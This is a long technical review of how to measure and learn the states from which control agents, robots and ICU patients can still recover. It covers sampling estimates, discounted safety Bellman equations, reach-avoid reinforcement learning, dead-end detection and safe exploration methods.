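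Both estimates depend on classifying each run correctly, which is hard where the boundary between outcomes is intricate. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, simulated a driven pendulum with a fractal boundary at several levels of numerical precision. Some starting states led to different outcomes at different precisions, but the shares estimated from 1,000 states mostly stayed within one standard error. In a second system, where every state has states with other outcomes arbitrarily close to it, the shares changed by up to 50%. Schultz and colleagues suggest repeating the estimate at lower precision and checking that the change is smaller than the sampling error. The pendulum also shows a limit of the one-success argument, since a simulated recovery that starts very near such a boundary may result from rounding error.

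### Why the error does not grow with dimension

If the true share of successes is p and the tester makes N independent runs, the standard error of the estimate is

√( p(1 − p) / N )

The standard error of a proportion p estimated from N independent runs is √(p(1 − p)/N). For p = 0.9 and N = 1,000, this is about 0.0095, so a 95% interval extends roughly 0.019 either side of the estimate. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula because each run contributes only a yes or a no. Menck and colleagues used 500 runs per estimate for networks with 300 state variables, and the standard error stayed below 0.023. Dividing the same state space into a grid with ten cells along each axis would produce 10³⁰⁰ cells.

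*Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) reports that computing time per run grows "at least linearly" with the number of variables. The larger limitation is that the estimate gives only the size of a set, not its shape. A tester who knows that an agent recovers from 90% of a region still doesn't know whether it would recover from its current state.

The number of dimensions can also matter because it can change p, the share of states from which the agent recovers. Suppose an agent recovers from every state inside a ball, and the tester draws states from the smallest cube that contains it. The ball fills 79% of the cube in two dimensions but only 0.03% in twelve. In twelve dimensions, 1,000 runs would probably include no recovery, so the estimate would be zero, though its absolute error would still be tiny. Menck and colleagues therefore advise choosing a region in which p is usually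 above one sixth, which keeps the error of 500 runs below a tenth of the estimate.

When every run has the same result, the formula gives an error of zero, which is wrong. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016) uses 200 runs for each node of its simulated power grids and replaces the formula with the Agresti–Coull method. At 95% confidence, this method adds about two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures before calculating the share of successes.

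### Sampling with a search

Hellmann and colleagues write that, as far as they know, sampling methods are "impossible for viability", because whether a state is viable depends on the optimal control, which may be unknown. This is correct for plain sampling, which runs one policy once from each starting state. But a tester can also sample starting states and then search for a way to recover from each.

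In *Randomized Algorithm* (2008), Djeridane, Cruck and Lygeros applied the deletion procedure to random points instead of a grid, trying a range of controls at each point. For an accuracy of 5% in two dimensions, their method needed 22,000 points, while the grid method used for comparison needed 549. In five dimensions, theirs needed 350,000 and the grid method about 2.5 million. They infer that the number of random points grows only polynomially with dimension, but four test cases cannot establish that. Between four dimensions and five, the number of random points nearly tripled while the grid grew by only a third.

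Testing one policy from 1,000 starting states takes 1,000 rollouts, while searching through up to 500 action sequences from each state may take 500,000. Better search methods need fewer attempts. *VBOC* (2023), a method for robot arms, uses optimal control to look for states on the edge of the viability kernel, and algorithms that learn from experience can apply what they discover in one state to others.

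The search also introduces a bias that sampling more starting states cannot remove. Suppose 60% of the states in a region are recoverable and the search finds a recovery from 80% of those. As the tester samples more states, the estimate will converge on 48%. To bring it closer to 60%, the tester has to search harder from each state. The search is most likely to miss recoveries near the boundary, where few actions work, so the recoverable region it finds will tend to be smaller than the real one.

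This bias is on the cautious side, because a complete, successful recovery in a deterministic system proves that recovery was possible. The random-point method can err in either direction. It accepts a point if a control leads near a surviving point, but the state actually reached may not be viable even if its neighbour is. It can also delete a viable point because no sample fell where one was needed. Djeridane and colleagues acknowledge that a bad approximation is always possible.

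### Runs that end too soon

A run that survives 1,000 steps may still fail later. Statisticians call such a run censored because observation ended before any failure occurred. For example, the doomed spaceship that takes almost seven seconds to crash from s = 0.6 would pass a five-second test. Short survival tests therefore make false-safe errors, which means they classify doomed states as recoverable. Unfinished deletion can cause the same error by leaving some doomed states on the list.

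A time limit has the opposite effect in a test of return. A run that has not reached its target by the deadline might have reached it later, so stopping early makes recovery look rarer than it is. The same 1,000-step limit can therefore make an agent look better than it is on one measure and worse on the other.

Longer tests help, but there is no general rule for how long is enough. Survivability never rises as t increases, and if it levels off, testers often take the plateau as the long-run value. This works for the power grid, where the outcome usually depends on what happens in the first second. It would mislead them about another of Hellmann and colleagues' examples, a network of 16 simulated neurons in which failure means that all of them fire in step, as in an epileptic seizure. With an intermediate number of connections, most runs go on for a long time without failing, but every run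 fails eventually, so long-run survivability is zero.

Pooling many short runs does not replace a long one. If 100 runs of 1,000 steps contain no failure, the rule of three puts the risk at no more than 3 in 100,000 per step. At that rate, an agent running for 100,000 steps would fail with probability 95%. This calculation also assumes that the risk is the same at every step, which is false for a doomed state, where the risk may be zero for a while and then rise to certainty.

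A finite run can prove that its starting state is viable forever if it ends in a state already known to be safe. For example, a car that has stopped before the wall can stay there, so a run of a few seconds that ends with the car stopped is enough. In a deterministic system, a run that returns exactly to an earlier state also proves this.

### When the same action can have different results

When outcomes are random, a single successful recovery proves only that recovery is possible, since it may have been luck. Repeated runs can still bound a policy's probability of success. If a policy recovers in all 100 runs from the same state, its success rate is above 97% at 95% confidence, and the best policy must do at least as well. But if it fails in all 100, the runs put no upper limit on how often a better policy could succeed.

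Searching for a policy that recovers can also make a state look safer than it is. Suppose a tester tries 50 policies ten times each, and every policy has a true recovery rate of 50%. There is a 94% chance that at least one will succeed eight times or more. If the tester reports that score as the state's chance of recovery, the estimate will be too high. The tester can avoid this by choosing a policy first and then testing it on fresh runs.

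One run per state is still enough to estimate an average over a region, with the same standard error as before, according to *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* (2018). But one run per state cannot show how the risk is distributed across the region. An average recovery rate of 90% could mean that the agent always recovers from nine states in ten and never from the tenth, or that it has a 90% chance of recovering from every state. Only the first case has a point of no return for this agent. Running the agent twice from each state distinguishes the two cases, because the results always agree in the first and differ 18% of the time in the second.

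Random outcomes also make it harder to draw conclusions about unlimited time. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) study systems with continuous, known dynamics and independent random disturbances of limited size, whose probabilities are unknown. They prove that if the safe region of such a system contains no robust invariant set (a set of states that no permitted disturbance can push the system out of), the system eventually fails with probability one, whatever state it starts in.

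Where one does exist, it serves the same purpose as the stopped car. Wu and colleagues compute the set from the dynamics and then use sampled disturbances to certify a wider region from which the system probably reaches it. The number of samples must be at least

M = (2/ε)( ln(1/δ) + m )

where ε is the permitted chance that a step goes wrong, δ is the chance that the samples were misleading, and m is the number of adjustable coefficients in the function that describes the region. If the approach takes at most K steps, the system stays safe for ever with probability at least (1 − ε)^K. With ε = 0.01 and K = 10, that is 90%.

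Dimension matters again because the result is the set itself and not only its size. A polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients in two variables and 1,820 in twelve. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the formula requires about 4,400 samples for two variables and 365,000 for twelve. Testing a finished set on fresh samples avoids this growth, but someone has to find the set first. *Computing controlled invariant sets from data using convex optimization* (Korda, 2019) bounds the volume by which the learned set extends beyond the true one in systems where the controller still has choices to make. The bound tightens as the degree of the polynomial rises, but it includes a constant that depends on the dimension.

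### Where to start the runs

A competent agent spends little time near a point of no return, so a log of its ordinary work contains few of the states that matter most for this measurement. A thousand uneventful runs show that the agent rarely gets into trouble, but not what it would do near the boundary. To find that out, testers have to start some rollouts there. They can set the state directly in a simulator, but someone has to bring a physical robot to that state.

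The critical region can be thin. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) simulated a car that must brake to avoid hitting the one in front. They calculated a set of safe starting states assuming the car could brake at 8 m/s², then tested the set with a car that could brake at only 3 m/s². This car crashed from 0.845% of the set, in a small area near the boundary. Of a thousand runs started evenly across the set, about eight would end in a crash.

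Starting more runs near the boundary distorts the failure rate unless the tester corrects for it. The correction, called importance sampling, weights each run by

w(s) = (ordinary probability of starting at s) / (probability used in the test)

Suppose a strip along the boundary contains 1% of the starting states, and the agent fails from half of the states in the strip and from no others, so the true failure rate is 0.5%. Of 1,000 ordinary runs, about 10 start in the strip and 5 fail. If the tester instead draws half the runs from the strip alone and half from the whole region, about 505 start in the strip and 252 fail. Weighting each failure by 1/50.5 to correct for oversampling the strip gives an estimate of 0.5%, but the standard error falls from 0.22 to 0.03 percentage points.

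The tester has to know roughly where the strip is. Dietrich and colleagues find it with a statistical model, which they update after each simulated run and use to choose the next starting state, usually near the current estimate of the boundary. They still draw some states from the whole region in case the estimate is wrong. In the car example, their upper limit on the failure rate approached the true value much faster than the limit from plain sampling.

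The gain from importance sampling was smaller for a simulated quadrotor drone with twelve state variables, where the model missed some failures and only 15% of the runs came from the suspected region. After a million runs, the upper limit on the failure rate was 1.38% with importance sampling and 1.43% with plain sampling, compared with a true rate of about 1.37%.

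## Learning the boundary from experience

Sampling gives the share of a region from which an agent recovers, but to judge a particular state, testers need a function that covers every state, including untried ones. Learning methods build this function by passing information backwards from failures. They follow the reasoning of the deletion procedure but use experience instead of a known transition rule.

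### Learning how many safe actions remain

Heim and colleagues show how an agent can learn their measure Λ, the quantity of actions that keep a state viable, without a model of the dynamics. The agent takes action a in state s and observes only the next state s′ and whether it is a failure. It then updates its estimate for that pair:

Λ̂(s, a) ← 0 if s′ is a failure, otherwise Λ̂(s′)

Here Λ̂(s′) is the number of actions in s′ whose estimates are still above zero. Suppose every estimate for the five-state spaceship starts at 3, the number of actions. In state 4 all three actions end in a crash, so once the agent has tried them all, Λ̂(4) is 0. The next time the ship drops from state 3 to state 4, the estimate for that action also becomes 0. Eventually hovering is the only action in state 3 with an estimate above zero, and Λ̂(3) settles at the correct value of 1.

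The convergence proof for finite systems follows the same order. The estimates reach zero first in the doomed states that can last only one more step, then in those that can last two, and so on. The proof requires the agent to keep sampling every state-action pair at random, without limit.

For viable pairs, the estimates also have to start too high. Suppose the estimate for hovering in state 3 starts at 0, like those for the other two actions. Hovering leads back to state 3, where no action has an estimate above zero, so the update gives 0 again no matter how often the agent hovers. An estimate that starts too low can therefore stay too low forever. High starting estimates avoid this problem, but an agent that trusts them will crash often.

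Heim and colleagues handle this conflict with two sets. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates each state-action pair's value and the uncertainty of that estimate, assuming that similar pairs have similar values. The optimistic set contains the pairs with at least a modest probability of being viable, and the method counts the actions in this set when it updates its estimates. The cautious set contains the pairs that probably lead to a state with a chosen reserve of safe actions, and the agent picks its moves from this set. It takes the cautious action whose value is most uncertain or, if no cautious action is available, the action most likely to qualify. After a crash, it restarts from a random state in the cautious set.

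In a test on the continuous spaceship, the starting guess was deliberately poor, with most of the optimistic set outside the true viable set. After 250 actions, about 20 of which (8%) ended in a crash, the estimate nearly matched the true set. A simulated runner on a springy leg needed 500 actions, about 40 of which (8%) ended in failure, to learn a slightly cautious version of its viable set. The failures were more frequent along one edge of the set, where Λ changes abruptly and the smoothness assumption is wrong. Along the other edges Λ shrinks gradually towards zero, so the model could infer the boundary with few failures or none.

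Both problems have one state variable and one action, and Heim and colleagues could compute the right answer by brute force, which helped them choose the model's settings. The convergence proof does not cover the Gaussian-process version, and old samples keep outdated estimates that can interfere with newer ones. Heim and colleagues recommend the method for robots whose failures are "costly but not critical".

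### The safety Bellman equation

Most methods for larger systems learn the safety value instead. Researchers call its recurrence the safety Bellman equation:

V(s) = min { h(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

where h is the failure margin and s′ is the state that action a leads to. Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, can turn such an equation into an update rule. The learner computes the right-hand side from its current estimates and moves V(s) towards the result. In large systems, a neural network stores the estimates.

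However, the equation can have many solutions. Let the spaceship's margin be 1 in states 1 to 4 and −1 at the crash. In state 3, hovering leads back to state 3 and the other two actions lead to a value of −1, so the equation becomes V(3) = min { 1, max { V(3), −1 } }. Every number from −1 to 1 satisfies it. The true value is 1, but a learner that starts at −0.5 stays there, for the same reason that a low estimate of Λ is self-confirming.

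Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this problem with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ min { h(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

One can read γ as the probability that the run continues for another step. With probability 1 − γ it stops, and only the present margin counts. For state 3 the equation becomes V(3) = (1 − γ) + γV(3), and its only solution is 1. More generally, the discounted update is a contraction: it shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times what it was. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same solution from any starting point.

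### The bias from discounting

That solution differs from the true safety value, and always in the dangerous direction. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure, where it is −1. If Vₙ is the discounted value n steps before the failure, then V₀ = −1 and

Vₙ = (1 − γ) + γVₙ₋₁ = 1 − 2γⁿ

All these states are doomed, so their true safety value is −1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value is −0.80 one step before failure, −0.06 six steps before and +0.04 seven steps before, so doomed states look safe when failure is seven or more steps away. With γ = 0.99 this threshold is 69 steps, and with γ = 0.999 it is 693.

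With discounting, enlarging the positive margins can also change the sign of a safety value, which never happens without discounting. If the margin is 10 until the failure, which still scores −1, a state n steps before the failure has a discounted value of 10 − 11γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, a state one step before the failure scores +0.1. The bias is smaller for a margin that shrinks as failure approaches, such as the distance to a wall.

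A γ very close to 1 reduces the bias but slows learning. Each full round of updates is guaranteed only to multiply the remaining error by γ, so halving it can take 7 rounds at 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. These numbers match the earlier ones because both are the smallest n for which γⁿ is below one half. Engineers therefore start training with a low γ, which soon gives a rough solution, and raise it towards 1 in stages. Each stage starts from estimates that are already nearly right, and the solution approaches the true safety value as γ rises.

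### Reaching a target safely

When the task is to reach a target without failing on the way, discounting has the opposite effect. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, add a target margin r, which is positive inside the target and negative outside it. With the signs used here, their discounted equation is

V(s) = (1 − γ) min { r(s), h(s) } + γ min { h(s), max { r(s), maxₐ V(s′) } }

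A run that stops early now counts as a failure unless it has already reached the target. Suppose r is −1 outside the target and 1 inside it, and h is 1 everywhere along the route. A state n steps from the target then scores 2γⁿ − 1. With γ = 0.9, states seven or more steps away score below zero and look lost, even though the agent could reach the target from them. Hsu and colleagues prove that for any γ below 1, every state with a favourable value belongs to the viable-capture basin, and that under mild conditions these states fill the basin as γ approaches 1.

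Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards and penalties over time, and Hsu and colleagues show why this is a poor substitute for the reach-avoid equation. They simulated a particle that drifts upwards and has to steer around two thin obstacles to reach a target. Agents that received a reward for arriving and a penalty for crashing still hit the obstacles when they started in the central part of the map. Agents trained with the reach-avoid equation behaved correctly from nearly every starting point, with no penalty size to tune.

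The proof applies to exact solutions, which neural networks only approximate. A false success occurs when the network predicts a safe arrival but the learned policy then fails, though a safe arrival may still have been possible from that state. For a simulated car with three state variables, the false-success rate was 6.6% or 7.9%, depending on how sharply the car could turn. It was 20% for a lunar lander with six variables and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars.

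Hsu and colleagues therefore suggest simulating the learned policy from a state before relying on the network's prediction. With an accurate simulator, this rules out false successes in the single-car task. It helps less when there is an opponent. In the pursuit game, they took states from which the attacker had beaten the learned defender and tried up to 59,049 other sequences of moves for the defender in each round of the search. They found a way to stop the attacker in 33% of the sampled states, so the attacker's earlier success in those states had depended on the learned defender playing poorly.

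Another approach changes the formula so that the boundary stays in the right place for every γ. Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, discount only the future value. Leaving out their worst-case disturbance, the equation is

V(s) = min { h(s), max { r(s), γ maxₐ V(s′) } }

If r is 1 inside the target, a state n steps away scores γⁿ, which is positive at any distance. Setting r to −1 everywhere turns the equation into a viability test, where viable states score 0 and a state n steps from certain failure scores −γⁿ. The signs are correct, but the numbers can be too small to use. With γ = 0.9, a doomed state 100 steps before failure scores −0.00003, which no ordinary network is accurate enough to distinguish from zero. Distant failures are still hard to detect, now because of approximation error instead of a shifted boundary.

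Li and colleagues tested the method with γ = 0.99 on three simulated carts, which had six state variables in total. They sampled 1,000 states from the learned viability kernel and ran the learned policy for 600 steps from each. The policy kept the carts within their constraints in 79.2% of the runs. Some of the other runs may have started from viable states and failed because the policy made a mistake.

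In a reach-avoid version of the task, Li and colleagues also tried a penalty that lowers all the estimates. The success rate from states in the learned set rose from 85.4% to 91.3%, while the set shrank by 17.5%. The networks had trained for different lengths of time, so the penalty may not account for the whole improvement.

Researchers are still looking for discounted equations that keep the boundary exact. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes one whose boundary agrees closely with conventional Hamilton–Jacobi solutions in numerical tests. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores a policy βᵏ, with β between 0 and 1, if it first reaches a known safe set after k steps without failing, and zero otherwise. For a fixed policy, this score is positive in exactly the same states as the undiscounted score.

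### Looking further ahead

One-step updates spread information slowly. A failure first changes the estimate for the state just before it, then the one before that, and errors in the estimates spread in the same way. In λ-Reachability, Chen and colleagues replace the single step with a random number of steps n. Because the method evaluates a fixed policy, the update involves no choice between actions. With the signs used here, the update moves V(sₜ) towards

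min { h(sₜ), h(sₜ₊₁), …, h(sₜ₊ₙ₋₁), b }

where b is the current estimate V(sₜ₊ₙ) with probability δⁿ and otherwise drops out of the minimum. The probability that n = k is (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹, so the average number of steps is 1/(1 − λ), or 100 when λ = 0.99.

In the one-step method, γ controls both the speed of learning and the size of the bias, and improving one makes the other worse. In λ-Reachability, any δ below 1 makes the update a contraction, and raising λ towards 1 removes the bias. With both at 0.99, the values that Chen and colleagues use, the contraction factor is

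(1 − λ)δ / (1 − λδ) ≈ 0.50

so each round of updates at least halves the error, whereas a one-step update with γ = 0.99 may remove only 1% of it. The method still makes distant doomed states look safe, but the distance is greater. In the earlier example, the value n steps before failure becomes 1 − 2(1 + 0.01n) × 0.99ⁿ. This turns positive at 167 steps instead of 69, provided the recorded runs are long enough.

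Chen and colleagues tested the method on the Unitree G1 humanoid, in tasks that involved balancing and avoiding moving obstacles. The table gives the false-safe rate, which here is the share, among states followed by a failure, that the network classified as safe. The last column gives the rate for a best case, a network trained directly on the worst margin that followed each state in a complete run.

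| Task | One-step, discounted | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.99 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 49.3% | 31.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 59.7% | 45.5% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Simulation, obstacles | 60.5% | 48.0% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| Real robot, flat ground | 45.2% | 18.8% | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Real robot, obstacles | 72.2% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 23.2% |

In simulation, looking further ahead removed most of the errors. When experimenters pushed the real robot or threw balls at it, the network still missed between a fifth and a third of the states that led to failure. Even the best-case network missed about as many on flat ground, so the difference between simulation and reality probably causes most of the remaining error there. The shorter horizon of λ = 0.5 did slightly better than λ = 0.99 in that task. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensor readings make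 long predictions less reliable.

The warnings on the real robot still came much earlier than with the one-step method. With λ = 0.99, the network gave on average 81% of the longest possible warning time on flat ground and 74% with obstacles, compared with 62% and 14% for the one-step method. These figures rely on the assumption that a run that ended safely would have stayed safe.

### When averages hide doom

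Random outcomes introduce another error. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version of the discounted equation for random dynamics that averages V over the possible next states. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of leading to a state with a safety value of 5 and a 10% chance of leading to a doomed state with a value of −10. The average is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5, so the action looks safe. If the doomed state's value were −50 instead, the average would be −0.5 and the action would look unsafe, although only the size of the margin has changed and the risk of doom is still 10%.

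One solution is to score every failure as 1 and every survival as 0, so that the average is the probability of failure. Another is to average only the worst outcomes, a quantity called the conditional value at risk. In the example, the average is −10 over the worst tenth of outcomes and 2 over the worst half. The chosen fraction determines how rare a disaster must be before it has little effect on the measure.

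### Learning from records alone

Sometimes experiments are impossible. A hospital cannot give patients random treatments to find out which conditions are hopeless, but it has records of what doctors did and who survived. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) uses such records to look for dead-ends, which are states where death is unavoidable.

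Dead-end discovery learns two functions of a state s and a treatment a. Q_D comes from a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, so −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of death after that treatment. Q_R comes from a reward of 1 for recovery and gives the highest achievable probability of recovery. Each patient's record ends in death or recovery, so the method can use γ = 1 and avoid the bias from discounting. In theory, a state is a dead-end exactly when Q_D = −1 for every treatment.

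The same function limits how often a policy π should choose each treatment:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

If a treatment leads to a dead-end or immediate death with probability 0.8, a policy that obeys this rule chooses it at most 20% of the time. The rule only identifies treatments to avoid, which takes less data than finding the best one.

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. Each state summarised 44 measurements from a four-hour period, and the 25 treatments combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers trained the networks on data from three quarters of the patients. The test group contained 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died.

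The system raised a red flag when the median treatment had a Q_D of −0.25 or lower and a Q_R of 0.75 or lower, which corresponds to an estimated risk of death of at least 25%. Fatemi and colleagues used the median treatment because the highest-scoring one might have scored well because of a lack of data. A red flag therefore means that a patient is at high risk, not that no treatment could help.

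Up to 48 hours before death, the system classified 2.7% of the patients who died as already in a dead-end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. If those rates apply to the whole test group, that is about eight patients who died and five who survived. Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when survivors greatly outnumber deaths, and every flagged survivor had been in at least one state that was wrongly marked as a dead-end. Flags that lasted were more informative, with a red flag persisting for more than eight hours in 32.6% of the patients who died and 0.5% of survivors.

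Records also contain only the treatments that doctors chose, so even records from more patients could not show that every other treatment would have failed. Some of the recorded deaths followed a decision to stop treatment. If doctors withdrew care because they thought a patient could not recover, the data would support their judgement even if it was wrong. Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading red flags as exact dead-ends, and they did not test the system on data from another hospital.

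Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the whole distribution of outcomes and average only its worst part. They also add a penalty that lowers the scores of treatments that are rare in the data. On 6,188 patients with sepsis, the two changes together raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.66 to 0.79. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. Either change alone raised it to 0.77.

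The new method gave warnings ten hours earlier on average, but it also flagged survivors earlier by a similar amount, so part of the difference comes from a more sensitive alarm. The worst-case average also gives some patients who are likely to survive the same score as patients in a true dead-end. If death scores −1 and survival 0, a patient with a 10% risk of death already averages −1 over the worst tenth of outcomes. The measure can therefore warn of danger early, but it cannot locate the point of no return.

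### Exploring with a way back

An agent that learns by trial and error needs to explore, and most of the methods above learn where the boundary is by crossing it. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but a physical robot may survive only a few failures. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that networks can lose what they learned earlier as they train, which makes safety hard to guarantee within a limited number of attempts. Alternatively, the agent can explore only where it can still return.

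*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety for an agent that is unsure how its surroundings work. A plan for exploring is safe at level 0.9, for example, if a return policy would bring the agent home with probability at least 0.9 after a recall at a random time. This probability accounts for chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether such a plan exists is NP-hard, so no known fast method works in every case.

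They also show that simpler definitions fail. Labelling each state and action as safe or unsafe ignores repetition. If a rope bridge has a 1% chance of breaking on each crossing, one crossing may be acceptable, but a thousand would almost certainly end in a fall, so the same action can be part of a safe plan or an unsafe one. Requiring that some way home always exists is not enough either, because the agent may not know which way it is. If the way home is equally likely to be the left or the right tunnel, and the wrong one is a trap, the agent has only an even chance of returning.

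The remaining definition averages all the possible dynamics into one model. Suppose a door either opens at the first push or never opens, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each push has an even chance of working, so an agent that keeps pushing is almost sure to get out. In fact, half of these agents would stay trapped forever. Like the averaged safety value, this model combines two very different possibilities into a single number.

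Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm uses the averaged model but subtracts a penalty whenever the result of an action is uncertain. This lets a planner efficiently compute a lower bound on the probability of return. For the door, the penalty is 0.5 per push and the bound is 0, although the true probability is 0.5. The algorithm may therefore avoid places that it could have explored safely. It can handle grids of up to 50 by 100 cells.

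Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, simplify the problem by assuming that the agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. Their example is a rover exploring unknown terrain. The agent starts in a small set of states known to be safe and can measure a safety feature, such as the slope of the ground, wherever it goes. It enters a new state only if three conditions hold:

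- the measurements so far imply that the state is safe
- the agent can reach it from the states it already considers safe
- a route leads from it back to those states, through safe states only

The safety condition relies on a limit to how fast the feature can change. Suppose the rover can handle slopes of up to 30 degrees, the slope changes by at most 2 degrees per metre, and measurements show that the slope at one spot is at most 22 degrees. Every spot within 4 metres is then safe. Among the spots that could enlarge the safe set, the rover goes to the one whose slope is most uncertain, measures the slope there and repeats. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent explores everything it can safely reach and return from, up to a chosen accuracy, without entering an unsafe state.

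That guarantee depends on a feature that gives warning before a failure. A rover can see the ground getting steeper, but Heim and colleagues' agent learns for certain only when it crashes. Heim and colleagues also point out that people have to choose the feature and often set the limit more cautiously than necessary. Exploration of this kind also maps a different set from the viability kernel. For example, the spaceship would never enter state 3, where it can survive but cannot return.

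Several later projects trained neural networks to keep agents able to recover. *Leave No Trace* (2017) trained a second policy to return the agent to its starting state, and this policy took over when the estimated chance of returning became too low. *Recovery RL* (2020) first learned from recorded failures which actions were risky, then trained a separate recovery policy to take over when the risk passed a limit. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) trained a network to guess which of two observations came first, because the order is easy to guess when a change is hard to reverse. This method needed no recorded failures, but it cannot identify failures on its own, since some irreversible actions are correct, such as a robot welding the right two parts together. More recent safety filters, including the one in *CrossSafe*, also use a learned estimate of danger, but they train it with the safety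 Bellman equation.

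## High-dimensional states and learned world models

The braking car has two state variables, so a computer can tabulate its safety value on a grid. With 100 cells along each axis, a grid has 10⁴ cells in two dimensions and 10¹² in six. At four bytes per cell, the six-dimensional table takes up four terabytes, and the solver has to go through it many times. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (Kaynama and Oishi, 2013) puts the practical limit of grid methods at four dimensions. Faster computers help little, because handling 100 times as many cells allows only one more variable.

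A drone has at least twelve state variables, and a robot that works from camera images may have no list of them. For such systems, testers can only estimate the recoverable region. Overestimating its size is dangerous, while underestimating it is only wasteful.

### Shortcuts that depend on structure

If the parts of a system don't affect one another, each part can have its own grid. Six variables that split into two groups of three need 2 × 10⁶ cells instead of 10¹². For linear systems, Kaynama and Oishi prove that combining the separate kernels gives the exact kernel of the whole system if each control and each constraint applies to only one part.

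If the parts share a control, the method can fail badly. Kaynama and Oishi give an example in which x₁ and x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u

dx₂/dt = x₂ − u, with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1

Each variable can be held in place forever on its own, so the separate analyses classify every state in the square as viable. But at the corner (1, 1), keeping x₁ within bounds requires u = −1 and keeping x₂ within bounds requires u = +1, so the system leaves the square at once. Adding the two equations cancels u and shows that x₁ + x₂ grows exponentially in magnitude unless it is exactly zero. Over unlimited time, only the states on the line x₂ = −x₁ are viable, and the split analysis makes a false-safe error everywhere else in the square.

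A more cautious method analyses a few variables and treats the influence of the rest as a worst-case disturbance. This avoids counting non-viable states as viable but may discard many viable ones. Kaynama and Oishi instead change the coordinates of a linear system so that it splits into nearly separate parts, which works best when some variables change much faster than others. They used this method to compute a cautious kernel for a six-variable system.

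Other methods replace the grid with a simpler description of the set. *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (Kaynama, Gillula and Tomlin, 2014) reviews several of them and introduces a new one that samples directions.

| Method | Structure it needs | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Separate grids | Independent parts, no shared controls, separate constraints | None; too large if the parts share a control |
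| Polytopes (flat-sided shapes) | Linear dynamics, flat-sided constraints | Little, but the number of corners soon becomes unmanageable |
| Ellipsoids | Linear dynamics, convex constraints | Too small |
| Occupation measures | Polynomial dynamics and constraints | Too large |
| Support vector machine | Enough labelled points near the boundary | Either |
| Sampled directions | Linear dynamics, convex constraints | Too small |

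Deffuant, Chapel and Martin (2007) introduced the support-vector method. They keep the deletion procedure but describe the surviving states with a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a smooth boundary between two groups of points. A program can follow the slope of that boundary to find a viable control, so the computation no longer grows exponentially with the number of controls, though it still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

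Kaynama and colleagues start from a known viable state, pick a random direction and search along it for the last viable state. They repeat this for many directions, then take the convex hull of the states found, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In a linear system with convex constraints, any mixture of two viable states is also viable, because the controller can mix their controls in the same proportions. The hull therefore lies inside the true kernel.

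Real controllers act only at intervals, so a state might leave the permitted region and return between two checks. Kaynama and colleagues prevent this by shrinking the region by the greatest distance the system can travel in one interval. They applied the method to a flight problem with twelve variables. A safe estimate can still be much smaller than the true kernel. If the kernel were a ball in twelve dimensions and the search found the two ends of each axis, the convex hull of those 24 points would fill about six millionths of the ball.

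### Neural solvers

A neural network can store a safety value without a grid. DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin published in 2021, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. It measures how far the network's output violates the equation at random states and times, then adjusts the network to reduce the violation. But the equation includes the slope of the value in every direction, and networks often get slopes wrong, especially where the value has sharp corners.

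*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses controls without using slopes. For each control in turn, it simulates one step at the maximum setting and one at the minimum, and keeps the setting that leads to the higher value. With 79 controls this takes 158 evaluations, whereas trying every combination of extremes would take 2⁷⁹, or about 6 × 10²³. A second network learns to imitate these choices. Training works backwards from the final time in short windows, with a new pair of networks for each window.

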